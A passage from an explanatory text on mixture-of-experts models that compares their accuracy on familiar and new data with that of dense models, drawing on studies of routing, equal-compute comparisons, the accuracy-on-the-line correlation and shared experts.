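| Single model, equal data from each domain | 19.9 | 25.3 | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| One expert at a time | 18.4 | 28.8 | 13.8 | 21.1 |
| Weighted mixture of experts | 17.8 | 21.4 | 13.4 | 17.0 |

At the smaller size, using one expert at a time improves results on familiar text and worsens them on new text. This is the opposite of the trade-off in the two-rule example. In that example, every input after the flip still followed a rule that one of the experts knew, whereas a new domain of text may need knowledge from several experts. The figures for new domains already use the best expert for each domain, so better selection of a single expert could not have improved the average.

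The weighted mixture does better in both conditions. Its weights follow Bayes' rule, so an expert gets more weight if it predicted the preceding text well and if its domain had a high initial probability. Gururangan and colleagues estimated these initial probabilities from 100 sequences of the test domain, which the single model didn't receive. When they instead updated the probabilities only as the model processed the text, perplexity on new domains was still 21.9 at the smaller size and 17.1 at the larger. The advance sample therefore accounts for little of the gain at the smaller size. At the larger size, the mixture barely improves on the single model in either condition.

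Artetxe and colleagues compared mixtures with dense models at roughly equal computation, training every model on 300 billion tokens. The mixtures lost no ordinary accuracy before fine-tuning. On text like the training data, a mixture could match a dense model that used 8 to 16 times as much computation. The advantage was smaller in new domains. It was only 2 to 4 times on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes scientific papers and film subtitles. For the largest models, it nearly disappeared on a set of mathematics problems, where the mixture had a perplexity of 7.63 and the dense model 7.66.

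In the image experiments of Camposampiero and colleagues, almost every model scored perfectly on familiar combinations of attributes. The models with separate parameters for each attribute did better on new combinations with no visible loss of accuracy on familiar ones, though a small loss wouldn't show up on a test where nearly every model gets full marks. Such a test also can't help a developer choose between models. Camposampiero and colleagues tried several other selection criteria designed for new combinations, but none worked better than accuracy on familiar ones.

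### What counts as an equal comparison

Whether a mixture of experts appears less accurate than a dense model can depend entirely on which dense model it is compared with. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares small mixture language models with two dense baselines. One, with the same computation per token, performed about as well as the mixture throughout training. The other, with the same total number of parameters (about 84.7 million), beat every mixture but used about 93 times as much computation in its feed-forward blocks.

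*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that a carefully designed mixture can beat a dense model with the same total parameters, training computation and data. A sparse model uses less computation per token, so with the same total computation it can process more tokens or repeat the same text more often.

Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, trained three image classifiers with 11.44 million parameters each. The dense model classified 87.86% of validation images correctly, the one with soft routing 88.24% and the one with sparse routing 88.16%. Even with 10,000 validation images, sampling error would be about 0.3 points for each figure, so the three are effectively tied. The experts replaced only the final classifier, which holds about 2% of the parameters. The result shows that a small division can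 leave accuracy on familiar images intact, but the experiment didn't test new conditions.

Li, Rothermel and colleagues isolated the effect of division in another way, by splitting the feed-forward block of a dense model into two, four or eight smaller blocks, keeping all of them active and adding no parameters. This made the models worse at every size, whether the blocks were weighted equally or with learned weights. Equally weighted blocks can together represent anything the original block can, so the decline must come from training, not from a lack of capacity. The experiment doesn't measure the benefit of specialisation, because it has no selection among experts. But it suggests that sparse language models usually do better because they have more parameters, not because they are divided.

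### Do the two accuracies rise together?

The idea of a trade-off conflicts with a well-known earlier finding. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared in-distribution and OOD accuracy across many models, training settings and amounts of data. The two had a strong positive linear correlation in tests on everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife photographs.

If that line applies, a model that loses ordinary accuracy should usually lose OOD accuracy as well. A higher OOD score alone also doesn't show that experts are unusually robust, since any model with higher ordinary accuracy would probably have one. To show that, the model would have to lie above the line, with higher OOD accuracy than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Nguyen and colleagues' model, for instance, was also more accurate than its rival on familiar wildlife cameras, which would predict part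 of its lead on unseen ones.

The two-rule example shows how both patterns can occur. The single line, the router that always picks A and the soft router fitted to the training mix all rely on A being common in training. Among these three, those with lower training error also have lower error after the flip. The two routers that treat the regimes equally have higher training errors but much lower errors after the flip. A correlation among models trained in the usual way therefore doesn't rule out a trade-off for models designed to ignore something in the training data.

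Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for a dataset of tissue samples. Mason and colleagues also used artificial corruptions, and found that models with nearly identical accuracy on single corruptions differed widely on combinations.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the correlation between ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can even become negative. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data contain nuisance features irrelevant to the true label. Shortcut features can have the same effect if they overshadow the more complex features that a model should use. For a linear classifier, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the OOD error and described the noise and nuisance features that make it large. When the correlation is negative,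 ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to which model will cope with new conditions.

### How shared parts can reduce the cost

Using separate experts does not reduce ordinary accuracy when the regimes would interfere strongly in one shared model, each expert has enough data, and the router is accurate. When the regimes have much in common, the best design may share some parameters between experts.

If only s of the d coefficients differ between the two rules, and the designer knows which ones, the model can learn the others from all the data. The extra error from limited data then falls from 2dσ²/n to (d + s)σ²/n in training, and from 9.1dσ²/n to (d + 8.1s)σ²/n after the flip. With ten coefficients, two of which differ, this error drops by 40% in training and by 71% after the flip. A shared part should therefore help most when a formerly rare regime becomes common.

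Evidence on shared experts in trained models is mixed. *Mixture of experts architectures for machine learning interatomic potentials* (2026) describes models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. A mixture with 64 experts, two of them shared, had 5.8% lower energy error and 6.1% lower force error than a dense model with a similar number of active parameters. That dense model was a wider version of a smaller one, and widening it had already reduced the errors by 18.1% and 17.0%, so most of the total improvement came from using more parameters per input. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the shared experts from that of the other experts.

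Li, Rothermel and colleagues tested shared experts more directly. Adding one to a language model never improved the results and often made them worse. To keep computation equal, they had to shrink the part of the model that the router could choose from, so the shared expert reduced the capacity of the specialised ones. They measured average loss on held-out text from several sources. That measure doesn't test a change in the regimes' proportions, where the calculation predicts the largest benefit.

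Running more experts on each input can also make a poorly chosen expert less harmful, since each choice matters less. Teng and colleagues' method for reducing the harm from routing errors raised average benchmark accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when the router selected 6 experts per token, but by only 0.6 points when it selected 12. Standard training also gave slightly better results with 12 experts than with 6 (61.9% against 61.0%), although the extra computation may explain this.
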